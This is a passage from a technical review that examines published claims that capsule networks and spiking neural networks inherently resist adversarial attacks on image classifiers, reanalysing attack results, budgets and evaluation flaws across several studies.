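Researchers also expected the agreement between votes to help. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) explain in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* that an ordinary neuron compares one incoming vector with its learned weights, while a capsule compares many incoming votes with each other and looks for a tight cluster. Each vote has 16 numbers, so a tight cluster rarely forms by chance. If two unrelated votes had an even chance of matching in each number, they would match in all 16 only once in 65,536 cases. An attacker who makes the network detect a few false parts would therefore seem to need their positions, sizes and angles to all fit the same false object.

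That argument covers accidental matches, but an attacker can follow the gradient to a change that moves many votes together. The votes all come from ordinary convolutional layers underneath the capsules, so they aren't independent, and changing one pixel can alter many of them. Tolerance of rotated digits is also weak evidence of resistance to attack, because nobody chose those rotations to fool the network. The claim still spread without tests. Kumar, Karthika and Parameswaran (2018), in *Novel Deep Learning Model for Traffic Sign Detection Using Capsule Networks*, wrote in their abstract that capsule networks can overcome adversarial attacks, but they never attacked the network they built.

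### An early test on handwritten digits

In November 2017, Jaesik Yoon published one of the earliest tests as a code repository, *Adversarial Attack to Capsule Networks*. Yoon attacked a capsule network and a small convolutional network, both about 99% accurate on MNIST. The four attacks were FGSM, an iterative version with at most five steps, and a variant of each that pushes the prediction towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 5 to 50, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale.

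At a budget of 25, the capsule network was less accurate than the convolutional network under all four attacks, for example 81.2% versus 88.3% under FGSM. At 50, the largest budget, the capsule network was more accurate under FGSM (72.1% versus 52.9%) but less accurate under the iterative attack (42.3% versus 62.3%). A test using only FGSM at that budget would have suggested that capsule networks resist attack.

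The convolutional network's 62.3% is suspect because the iterative attack did less damage than the single-step attack, which Athalye and colleagues later listed as a warning sign. Under the most damaging attack on each network, the capsule network scores 42.3% at a budget of 50 and the convolutional network 51.1%. Adversarial training made a much larger difference than capsules did. After training on FGSM examples, the convolutional network scored 95.5% under FGSM at the same budget.

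### The EM-routing result

The best-known claim of resistance comes from Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, who tested a new kind of capsule. It has a 4×4 matrix for the pose, meaning the object's position and orientation relative to the viewer, and a separate number for the probability that the object is present. The routing uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting clusters to data. It treats each higher capsule as a Gaussian cluster of votes, and alternates between assigning votes to clusters and refitting the centre and spread of each cluster. The activation of capsule j is

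aⱼ = logistic(λ(βₐ − Rⱼ Σₕ (βᵤ + ln σⱼₕ)))

Rⱼ is the total weight of the votes assigned to the capsule, σⱼₕ is their spread in entry h of the matrix, βₐ and βᵤ are learned constants, and λ is a scaling factor. The logistic function maps the result to a probability. Halving the spread in all 16 entries lowers the sum by 16 × ln 2, or about 11, so a tight cluster activates a capsule far more strongly than a loose one. Hinton and colleagues note that the agreement measure in the 2017 design, by contrast, hardly distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement.

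The researchers trained a capsule network on smallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys in five classes. It misclassified 1.8% of the clean test images, while a convolutional baseline with over ten times as many parameters misclassified 5.2%. They attacked both networks with FGSM because it has only one setting, ε, and ignores the size of the gradient. A given ε reduced the baseline's accuracy much more than the capsule network's. With ε as small as 0.2, the baseline's accuracy fell well below the 20% expected from random guessing, while the capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%. The capsule network also did better under targeted attacks, and much better under an iterative version of FGSM. The researchers had rescaled each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so if ε is measured on the rescaled values, 0.2 is a fifth of the image's standard deviation.

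The 20% floor is a reason to doubt the claimed resistance. A successful untargeted attack pushes every image away from its correct class, so accuracy should fall below chance and approach zero as the budget grows. An attack that scrambled images without pushing them away from the correct class would also leave accuracy no lower than chance. The floor isn't conclusive, since a single large step can overshoot.

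Hinton and colleagues checked for one form of gradient obfuscation. The capsule network's input gradients contained a smaller share of exact zeros than the baseline's and were about 100 times smaller. In an earlier defence whose robustness came from numerical instability, the gradients were smaller by a factor of 10¹⁶. A factor of 100 shouldn't affect FGSM, but neither measurement shows whether the gradient points in a useful direction.

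In their black-box test, they generated adversarial examples with one convolutional network and tried them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not perform noticeably better than the second convolutional network. Because these examples rely on another network's gradients, they can work even on a network whose own gradients are of little use to an attacker. A network that was harder to fool would usually have some advantage in this test too. The capsule network's white-box advantage may therefore have come at least partly from poor gradients, but the paper gives no black-box figures to judge how much.

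The abstract reports only the white-box result, which others repeated. *Kernelized Capsule Networks* (2019) describes capsule networks as possibly robust, though not guaranteed to be, and proposes a different training method to make them more so. In *DARCCC* (2018), Frosst, Sabour and Hinton instead detected attacks by flagging images that the network reconstructs poorly.

### CapsAttacks and traffic signs

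In *CapsAttacks*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019) compared a capsule network with two convolutional networks on 32×32-pixel colour images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The capsule network followed a design by Kumar and colleagues that had reached 97.6% accuracy. The convolutional networks were a nine-layer VGGNet with 97.7% accuracy and a five-layer LeNet with 91.3%.

They adapted their attack from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*. That attack exploits the fact that people notice changes less where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot. It measures this variation as the standard deviation (SD) of a pixel and its eight neighbours, and defines the distance between the original and the altered image as

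D = Σᵢ δᵢ / SDᵢ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. A change of 0.1 adds 10 to the distance in a smooth patch of sky with an SD of 0.01, but only 0.5 in a patch of leaves with an SD of 0.2.

Luo and colleagues choose pixels by their gradients, so they need white-box access. Marchisio and colleagues use queries instead of gradients, so their attack is a score-based black-box attack. The attacker picks a target class and repeats the following steps.

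1. In each of the three colour channels, select the 100 pixels with the highest SD.
2. Compute the gap, which is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. It is negative until the attack succeeds.
3. For each selected pixel, query the network once with a small amount δ added and once with δ subtracted, and keep the direction that raises the gap more.
4. Multiply the improvement in the gap by the pixel's SD to get its priority.
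5. Change the 20 values with the highest priority by δ, which is 10% of the largest pixel value.
6. Recompute D, and stop if it exceeds a limit meant to mark the point where a person would notice the change.

Each iteration takes about 600 queries. The attack continues after the network changes its prediction, because a larger gap makes the false label more likely to remain after compression or resizing. Marchisio and colleagues set the limit separately for each image and reported results for two signs.

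| Sign and limit on D | Network | Confidence in the correct class | Target class and its confidence | Iterations to pass the limit | Iterations to fool the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h, 520 | Capsule | 0.037 | Double curve, 0.030 | 16 | 13 |
| 120 km/h, 520 | Capsule | 0.037 | Ice or snow, 0.025 | 12 | Not fooled by then |
| 120 km/h, 520 | VGGNet | 0.976 | 100 km/h, 0.021 | 3 | 9 |
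| 120 km/h, 520 | LeNet | 0.672 | 30 km/h, 0.178 | 13 | 6 |
| Children crossing, 250 | Capsule | 0.042 | 60 km/h, 0.033 | 5 | 21 |
| Children crossing, 250 | VGGNet | 0.96 | Ice or snow, 0.023 | 2 | Not fooled by then |

On the 120 km/h sign, the attack fooled the capsule network at iteration 13, at a distance of 434. It also fooled LeNet within the limit, but on VGGNet it exceeded the limit long before it succeeded. LeNet misclassified the second sign even without an attack. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that the capsule network was more robust than LeNet and slightly less robust than VGGNet.

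The networks' ranking depends on the measure. Every iteration makes 20 changes of the same size, so it took 120 changes to fool LeNet on the 120 km/h sign, 180 to fool VGGNet and 260 to fool the capsule network. By this count, the capsule network was the hardest to fool. VGGNet ranks higher by the distance D only because D weights changes by where they fall, and the changes that fooled VGGNet apparently fell in smoother areas.

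The researchers' method for computing D is also somewhat unclear. The only window size they give for the SD is 32×32, the whole image. With that window, the SD would be nearly the same for every pixel, and D would grow at nearly the same rate on all three networks. But for the same sign, D grew by about 33 per iteration on the capsule network and by at least 173 on VGGNet. Either the actual window was smaller, or changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the sum.

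### What single images can show

The capsule network's confidence of 0.037 seems extremely low next to VGGNet's 0.976. An even split across the 43 classes would give each one 0.023. Marchisio and colleagues called the small gaps between the capsule network's probabilities a serious issue and recommended changing the algorithm to raise the network's confidence.

The low number may come from how the software converts capsule lengths into probabilities. *capsnet-traffic-sign-classifier*, a public capsule program for the same 43 signs, applies softmax directly to the lengths. Lengths lie between 0 and 1, so even a perfect output, with one capsule at 1 and the other 42 at 0, gives a top probability of only e / (e + 42) = 0.061. At the lengths training aims for, 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for the others, the top probability is 0.050. Marchisio and colleagues don't say whether they used this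 program, but all the confidences they report for this network are below 0.061. The highest is 0.057, for a stop sign in *SeVuc* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study. There they also suggest that the two kinds of network may be calibrated differently, so the probabilities may not reflect how often each is right.

If this explanation is correct, raising the network's confidence wouldn't necessarily make it more robust. Multiplying all lengths by ten before the softmax would raise a confidence of 0.050 to 0.986 without changing any prediction, so the same altered images would fool the network.

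The capsule network nevertheless seems to have classified the 120 km/h sign with low confidence. Under the same formula, probabilities of 0.0370 and 0.0297 mean that the winning capsule was only 0.22 longer than the runner-up, whereas the network is trained to produce a lead of 0.8. VGGNet classified the same sign with very high confidence, so the attack started close to a class boundary on the capsule network and probably much further from one on VGGNet. The result might have been reversed for a sign that the capsule network recognised clearly and VGGNet barely recognised.

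The attack normally aims for whichever class the network ranks second, so the target classes also differ. This choice affects the result, as the attack exceeded the limit without succeeding when the researchers aimed for the capsule network's fifth-ranked class on the 120 km/h sign.

A single success proves that a black-box attacker can find adversarial examples for the capsule network, but it gives almost no information about how often such attacks succeed. Even if the two signs were a random sample, one success in two tries would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the true success rate.

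*SeVuc* added two CIFAR-10 images and a deeper capsule network, DeepCaps, which it compared with a 20-layer residual network of almost equal clean accuracy. On a picture of a truck, the attack fooled DeepCaps after six iterations and the residual network after five, both within the limit. On a picture of a bird, the attack reached the limit at iteration 9, when it fooled the residual network but not DeepCaps. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that DeepCaps was more robust. This reversed the earlier ranking of capsule and conventional networks, again mainly because of one image.

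### Four attacks on four datasets

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on each of four datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The two networks had almost identical clean accuracy on every dataset. On MNIST, the capsule network scored 99.40% and the convolutional network 99.39%. On CIFAR-10, they scored 88.21% and 88.22%, and on the other two datasets they differed by at most 0.25 percentage points.

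They used the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) with randomly chosen target classes on 500 images per dataset, and the untargeted DeepFool and boundary attacks on 1,000 images each. The fourth attack creates a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on many images, by adding up FGSM perturbations from batches of images until accuracy falls below 50%. They compared mean ℓ2 distortion, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A larger distortion suggests a more robust network.

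| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | Convolutional | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| CW | Capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | Convolutional | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Boundary | Capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | Convolutional | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | Capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
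| Universal | Convolutional | 6.71 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| Universal | Capsule | 11.45 | 5.31 | 8.59 | 2.70 |

Attacks needed a larger perturbation to fool the capsule network than the convolutional network in nine of the sixteen comparisons, and the result depended on both the dataset and the attack. On MNIST, the capsule network was harder to fool under every attack, with average CW perturbations of 1.82 for capsules and 1.40 for convolution. On CIFAR-10, the CW averages were 0.23 for capsules and 0.37 for convolution. Spread evenly over the image, 0.23 is a change of about one grey level per value. On SVHN, capsules looked twice as robust as convolution under DeepFool but slightly less robust under CW.

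DeepFool probably exaggerates the robustness of capsule networks. It can cause any misclassification, while CW had to produce a specific wrong class, so a good untargeted attack should need a smaller change than CW. DeepFool did need a smaller change on the convolutional network for all four datasets. On the capsule network it needed a larger one for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, so it missed smaller perturbations that would have worked, probably because routing makes its linear approximation inaccurate.

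The universal attack needed larger perturbations for the capsule network on every dataset, but Michels and colleagues found that the smaller perturbations made for the convolutional network also worked on the capsule network. Under the boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, the convolutional networks were more robust on three of the four datasets. However, the attack's perturbations on the convolutional networks were two to six times larger than DeepFool's, so they were far from the smallest that would work.

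Of the four attacks, CW gives the most credible comparison. Michels and colleagues converted each capsule's length F into a logit with arctanh(2F − 1), instead of using the margin loss, whose gradient is zero on confidently classified images. A length of 0.9 becomes 1.10, and a length of 0.1 becomes −1.10. They also required the target's logit to lead by κ = 1 on both kinds of network. This is stricter for capsules, because the winner leads by only 2.2 at the lengths training aims for, while a convolutional network with 99% confidence has a lead of at least 4.6. Even so, CW needed smaller perturbations for capsules on three datasets, although the differences on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were slight.

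Capsule networks are difficult to train, and Michels and colleagues had to change the architecture between datasets, so the effect of the dataset is hard to separate from the effect of the design. For CIFAR-10 they used three convolutional capsule layers and an extra category for votes that fit none of the ten classes. The large gap on CIFAR-10 may be due more to this network's design than to capsules in general.

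Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are not generally more robust to white-box attacks, and that it is hard to decide whether they or convolutional networks are more vulnerable. As *RobCaps* (2023) points out, the study did not test either architecture with adversarial training, so its results apply only to undefended networks. In 2021, Gu and colleagues' paper on vote attacks still described capsule networks as more robust to white-box attacks than comparable convolutional networks, at least under the popular attack protocols.

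## First claims that spiking networks resist attack, 2018 to 2021

Researchers began attacking spiking and capsule networks at about the same time, and again several expected the architecture itself to give some protection. They proposed four reasons: the input consists of discrete spikes, the neurons have thresholds, their potential leaks away, and the spikes are partly random. All four can hide a small perturbation, but some can also magnify one.

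### How a spiking neuron hides or magnifies a change

The neuron from the earlier example can do both. It has a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9 and a steady input, and here it resets to 0 after each spike.

| Input per step | Potential from the first step until it fires | Spikes at steps | Spikes in 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03 | 4 and 8 | 2 |
| 0.295 | 0.30, 0.56, 0.80, 1.01 | 4 and 8 | 2 |
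| 0.280 | 0.28, 0.53, 0.76, 0.96, 1.15 | 5 | 1 |

Lowering the input from 0.30 to 0.295 has no effect on the output. Lowering it to 0.28, a 7% reduction, delays the first spike by one step and halves the spike count over eight steps. The same reduction would lower a ReLU neuron's output by 7%.

Every input from about 0.291 to 0.369 produces the same two spikes, so the neuron's output has flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The flat stretches don't make the neuron less sensitive on average, because the jumps make up for them. They do help against small random changes, most of which don't cross a jump, but not against an attacker who targets neurons whose inputs are close to one.

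Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, illustrated the hiding effect with one image and its adversarial version. The ℓ2 distance between the two was 0.6 both before and after ReLU neurons, but 0.3 after leaky spiking neurons, with the spikes averaged over time. They concluded that spiking neurons shrink a perturbation at every layer. However, the neurons can also shrink differences within the image itself. With the leak factor of 0.99 used in this demonstration and a threshold of 1, inputs of 0.6 and 0.9 both produce a spike every second step, so a clear difference in brightness disappears. Halving the perturbation is useful only if the rest of the image keeps more than half its contrast.

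For the leak, Sharmin and colleagues derived how often a neuron fires under a constant input I, with threshold θ and leak factor β:

1/n = log β / log(1 − (1 − β)θ/I)

Here n is the number of steps between spikes, rounded up to a whole number. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.3 produces a spike every 4 steps at β = 0.9 and every 7 steps at β = 0.75. A stronger leak (lower β) means fewer spikes, which they regard as a source of robustness. But it can also make a neuron more sensitive to small changes in input. At β = 0.75, an input of 0.26 produces a spike every 12 steps, while an input of 0.25 never produces one.

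Rate coding makes the input discrete and random. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019) suggested in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* that this randomness might explain the resistance they saw in some tests. Over 50 time steps, brightening a mid-grey pixel by 8/255 adds 1.6 spikes on average, but the count varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the noise hides the change. Over 2,000 steps, the same change adds 63 spikes and the standard deviation is only 22, so a shorter window should protect better.

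This holds for one pixel, but a network adds up many pixels, which increases the attack's effect more than the noise's, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image count equally, the attack's total effect over 50 steps is about 25 times that of the noise.

### Ten flipped spikes

Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018) published the first study of adversarial examples for spiking networks, *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, and did not claim that these networks resist attack. They used a very small network on 16×16-pixel handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, with one input neuron per pixel connected directly to one output neuron per class. The output neurons spiked at random, and a higher potential made a spike more likely but not certain.

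Their white-box attacker changes the spike trains directly by adding spikes, removing them, or both. The attack first finds the class with the lowest predicted likelihood. At each step, it then adds or removes the single spike that most increases the likelihood of that class. The budget is the number of changed entries.

With eight time steps, an image has 256 × 8 = 2,048 entries. In a test with only two digits, 5 and 7, flipping ten entries (0.5% of the input) cut accuracy to 45%, which is below chance. Adversarial training with the same attack raised this to 87%. Random flips did far less damage than chosen ones. The output neurons' randomness was therefore not enough to protect this network. The randomness of rate coding didn't affect the attack, though, because the attacker changed the input after it was encoded.

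Bagheri and colleagues also tried time encoding, in which each pixel sends a single spike and brighter pixels send theirs earlier. This was much more vulnerable than rate coding, because removing one spike erases all the network's information about that pixel. Five flips cut accuracy to 34.2%, and adversarial training raised it to 77.5%. Choosing the class whose neuron fires first, instead of the one that fires most, made the network more resistant to added spikes but less resistant to removed ones.

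Bagheri and colleagues didn't test a conventional network, so their results don't show which kind is more robust.

### A spiking deep belief network

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *Is Spiking Secure?*, made that comparison with a black-box attack. Their spiking network was a deep belief network, a type that learns one layer at a time, mostly without labels. It had layers of 784, 500, 500 and 10 neurons and classified 96.2% of clean MNIST digits correctly. The researchers first added random noise to the test images.

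| Noise magnitude | Accuracy with normally distributed noise | Accuracy with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| 0.05 | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| 0.10 | 77.1% | 93.4% |
| 0.15 | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| 0.20 | 33.3% | 60.8% |
| 0.30 | 21.5% | 34.9% |
| 0.40 | 17.1% | 23.2% |

These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the researchers didn't run the noise test on a conventional network. They also scaled the pixels to run from 0 to 0.2 before converting them to spikes, and don't state whether they added the noise before or after scaling, so a magnitude of 0.15 could be 15% of full brightness or 75%. Either way, noise on 20 pixels in a corner hardly changed the accuracy, while noise on 20 pixels in the middle clearly lowered it.

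They used the same greedy algorithm as on traffic signs and compared the spiking network with a conventional one of the same size, which had 97.13% accuracy on clean images. They tested only one image, a handwritten 5 that the attacker tried to get classified as a 3. Each iteration changed ten pixels within a 5×5 or 7×7 window, and the distance D was limited to 22.

The attack worked steadily on the conventional network. It succeeded at iteration 14 with the small window, at a distance of 20.2, and at iteration 11 with the large one, at a distance of 21.2. On the spiking network, the probabilities fluctuated. With the small window, the probability of a 3 reached 31% at iteration 20, fell to 8% at iteration 21, and never exceeded that of a 5. With the large window, iteration 9 gave 51% for a 3, 49% for an 8 and 0% for a 5, but the probability of a 5 rose to 65% at the next iteration.

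Marchisio and colleagues ended by asking what makes spiking networks more robust to targeted attacks, but their results don't really support the premise that they are. With the large window, the attack fooled the spiking network at a distance of 10.9, about half the distance it needed on the conventional network. An attacker who can see the output could stop the attack at that point.

The jumps probably come from the random spikes. The algorithm decides which pixels to change by comparing small differences in probability, each measured with a single query. If the probabilities also change from run to run, its choice of pixels is partly random. For randomised models, Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging over the randomness and checking that the attack succeeds when the random draw is held fixed. Neither step appears in this study. The success at iteration 9 may also have been due to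 chance, so the test provides little evidence about how robust either network is.

### Opposite results on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Sharmin and colleagues moved to colour photographs and a deeper network, the nine-layer convolutional VGG-9. They compared three versions on CIFAR-10. The conventional version had a clean accuracy of 89.5%. A converted spiking version, which ran for 2,000 time steps, had 85.6%, and a version trained directly with spikes, which ran for 70 steps, had 87.1%.

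To attack a spiking network, the researchers copied its weights into a conventional network of the same shape, fed that network the average of the input's spike train, and ran FGSM on it. Under this white-box attack, with ε = 8/255, the conventional network lost 27.8 percentage points of accuracy, the converted spiking network 43.5 and the spike-trained one 35.5. The spiking networks did better than the conventional one under only one of the four white-box attacks, an iterative targeted one.

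The spiking networks lost more accuracy than the conventional network, even though the attack on them was less precise. Its gradient was exact for the conventional network but only approximate for the spiking ones, because the copy used to compute it had no thresholds, leak or spikes. This strengthens the evidence against inherent robustness.

In the black-box tests, where all three networks faced the same adversarial examples, the spiking networks lost less accuracy. Sharmin and colleagues attributed this to their randomness and behaviour over time. They also found that examples made from spiking networks reduced accuracy more than examples made from conventional ones, although the attack always computed its gradients on a conventional copy of the spiking network. In a targeted attack on the spike-trained network, raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 64/255 increased the accuracy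 loss from 6 to 50 points with examples from spiking networks, but only to 22 points with examples from conventional ones.

The conventional network still classified 61.7% of the images correctly, which is surprisingly good for an undefended model. The pixel scale may be part of the reason. The researchers shifted the pixel values to a mean of zero, with absolute values of up to 1. If the values ran from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allowed a change of only four grey levels.

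### Small margins in the 2020 study

Sharmin and colleagues made the best-known claim of inherent robustness in their 2020 study. They ran PGD for seven steps with a budget of 8/255 on a clear pixel scale of 0 to 1, and replaced the copied network with a surrogate gradient. The attack runs the spiking network, carries the gradient back through all time steps to the first layer, and treats the input as the average of its spike train. It then uses the sign of the result, as in standard FGSM or PGD.

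They again compared a conventional network, a converted one, and one that started as a converted network and was then trained with spikes. They tested VGG5 and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, and VGG11 on CIFAR-100.

| Network and test | Conventional | Converted spiking | Spike-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, clean | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| VGG5, white-box PGD | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| VGG5, black-box PGD | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
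| ResNet20, clean | 88.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| ResNet20, white-box PGD | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet20, black-box PGD | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, clean | 67.1% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| VGG11, white-box PGD | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG11, black-box PGD | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

White-box PGD reduced every network's accuracy to below 10%. The spike-trained networks were two or three percentage points more accurate than the conventional ones on CIFAR-10 and two points less accurate on CIFAR-100. It makes little sense to call any of them robust at this level, because even the best spiking network misclassified 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

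The study's claim rests mainly on the black-box tests, where the spike-trained networks gained between 0.9 and 6.7 points under PGD. Under FGSM, two of the three gains were 0.2 points or less. All the adversarial examples came from a separately trained conventional network with the same layout as the target. They may transfer less well to a spiking network because it differs more from the source than a conventional target does. That difference wouldn't make the spiking network harder to fool with examples generated from the spiking network itself.

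A further test on VGG5 partly answers this objection. When attacked with FGSM examples from a second spike-trained network, the spike-trained target scored 32.9% and the conventional one 31.3%. With PGD examples the scores were 17.0% and 13.8%, so the spike-trained target kept a small advantage.

In the same test, FGSM examples from a conventional network cut the spike-trained target's accuracy to 21.5%, doing more damage than examples from another spiking network. Normally, examples transfer better from a more similar network. The surrogate gradient was probably a poor guide for the attack, and if so, the white-box accuracies for spiking networks are too high as well. In the 2019 results, by contrast, examples from spiking networks were stronger than those from conventional ones. The main change between the two studies was the method of computing the gradient.

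The size of the advantage is uncertain too. Two tables in the paper give PGD results for what appears to be the same black-box test on VGG5. In one, the conventional, converted and spike-trained networks score 9.3%, 9.6% and 16.0%. In the other, they score 4.7%, 11.6% and 9.7%, so the converted network ranks first instead of the spike-trained one. The differences between the tables are about as large as the advantage under study.

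Sharmin and colleagues then tested their proposed reasons one at a time on VGG5. Cutting the window from 150 to 50 time steps raised accuracy under black-box FGSM by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Strengthening the leak by lowering the leak factor to as little as 0.95 raised accuracy under attack by 3 to 6 points. Converted networks needed 300 to 2,000 steps, and changing their window length made almost no difference, as expected if long windows average out the randomness.

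Rounding the pixels to two bits instead of four before the encoding helped both kinds of spiking network, and raised the converted network's accuracy from about 21% to 28%. But this kind of rounding, like a threshold, can turn a small change into a large one. If it leaves four evenly spaced brightness levels, a change of eight grey levels can push about 19% of pixel values across a boundary, and each of those pixels then changes by 85 grey levels. To target these pixels, an attacker would have to design the attack for this network rather than reuse one made on another. The attacker would also need a way around the rounding step's zero gradient, such as the BPDA method that broke thermometer encoding.

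All these tests used adversarial examples generated from a conventional network. Shorter time windows, more leak and coarser pixels each make a spiking network less like that source network, so they could reduce how well attacks transfer without making the spiking network more robust. The benefit of short windows also seems to depend on rate coding. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) repeated the test with direct encoding, on VGG11 and CIFAR-100, and found that fewer time steps lowered clean accuracy without significantly improving accuracy under attack. It also concluded that ordinary training is not enough to make such networks robust.

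### Threshold and time window

El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues reported much larger effects in *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters* (2020). They first compared a five-layer convolutional network with a spiking network of the same size on MNIST, under white-box PGD attacks. The convolutional network was slightly more accurate at small perturbation budgets. Accuracy was equal at ε of about 0.5 to 0.6, and at larger budgets the spiking network led by more than 50 percentage points.

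They then trained spiking networks with many combinations of threshold and time window, and attacked all those with a clean accuracy of at least 70%. Networks that were almost equally good on clean images reacted very differently:

| Threshold | Time steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 97% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 56 | 95% | 8% |

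At ε = 1.5, the spiking network did best with a threshold of 1 and 48 steps, beating the conventional network by up to 84%, apparently in percentage points. With a threshold of 2.25 and 56 steps, it did worse than the conventional network. El-Allami and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are inherently robust, but only with the right settings.

Even without an attack, accuracy didn't follow a clear pattern across the threshold and window settings. Some combinations that reached less than 16% clean accuracy lay between others above 89%. The method trains only one network per combination, so part of this variation may come from chance in training. Changing the threshold can also change how much useful surrogate gradient the attacker gets. A network that keeps 91% accuracy under attack may therefore be harder to fool than one that keeps 27%, or the attack may just work less well on it.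 Testing the 91% network on the examples that fooled the 27% network would have been a simple way to find out, but the study includes no transfer or other black-box test.

### What a budget of 1 can mean

The budgets look implausible. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image uniformly grey. The network then receives the same input every time and can't score more than about 11%, the share of the most common digit. With ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so an accuracy of 91% would prove that the attack had failed.

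El-Allami and colleagues don't state their pixel scale, but the possibilities can be narrowed down. The table converts their budgets to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Scale of the pixel values | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Whole range |
| −1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Standardised (mean 0.1307, standard deviation 0.3081) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

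On the 0-to-255 scale, ε = 1 is a single grey level, which is far too little to explain the conventional network's collapse. The −1-to-1 scale has the same problem as the 0-to-1 scale, since ε = 1 is enough to make every image grey. The remaining option is standardised pixels. El-Allami and colleagues used the software library Norse, whose tutorial *Training an MNIST classifier* standardises the images with exactly the values in the last row. They probably did the same, though their paper doesn't confirm it.

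On this reading, the curves crossed at a change of about 0.15 to 0.18, and the results at ε = 1 are no longer impossible, but they are still surprising. An undefended spiking network would have an error rate of 9% under PGD with a budget of 0.31, while Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network had one of 17.9% under a weaker attack (FGSM) with a smaller budget (0.25).

The result at ε = 1.5 is harder to believe. A change of 0.46 can raise black pixels to 0.46 and lower white ones to 0.54, which leaves 8% of the original contrast. If the lead of 84 points is correct, the spiking network still classified at least 84% of the digits correctly when the attacker could make this change or any other within the limit. It's much more likely that PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

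Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that accuracy falls to the level of guessing at high distortion, and the best spiking network also fails this basic check. El-Allami and colleagues don't report the number or size of the steps PGD took, so the attack may have been weak regardless of the surrogate gradient.

In *Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Paudel, Itani and Tragoudas (2021) pointed out that the evidence for resilient spiking networks came from tests with only a few attack models. Attacks designed for spiking networks later produced lower resilience figures, and *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that rate-coded networks of leaky neurons are not secure.

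## Attacks on capsule votes and on reconstruction-based detection, 2018 to 2021

The EM-routing study had found no clear advantage for capsule networks against transferred attacks. Its researchers then tried using another component, the reconstruction network, to detect and reject attacked images, which doesn't require classifying them correctly. Later work attacked this detector and then the capsule votes.

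### A detector that redraws the image

The detector works after the network has chosen a class. The decoder redraws the input from the longest class capsule. If a perturbed 4 activates the capsule for 3, the decoder tends to draw a 3 or a blur, and neither matches the input well. Frosst and colleagues flag an input x as an attack if

‖r(vₚ) − x‖₂ > θ

where vₚ is the winning capsule, r the decoder and θ a threshold. They set θ at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean validation images, without tuning it to any attack. The detector therefore rejects about 5% of clean images. If one input in a thousand is an attack, that makes about 50 false alarms for every attack.

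In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly. They counted an attack as undetected only if it fooled the classifier and passed the detector. For comparison, they gave decoders to two convolutional networks of the same size. One, the grouped network, splits its last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class, and its decoder receives only the predicted class's group.

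Ordinary untargeted PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of MNIST images, but the detector caught all of them. The detector did much worse against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack: 19% of CW attacks on MNIST and 94% on SVHN succeeded undetected. Qin and colleagues suspect the distance measure, because the ℓ2 distance between two colour photographs is a poor guide to whether they look alike.

### Attacking the detector too

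The decoder is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about the detector can follow its gradient as well. The reconstructive attack of Qin and colleagues splits each PGD step of size α in two:

1. Move the perturbation δ by αβ in the direction that raises the classification loss.
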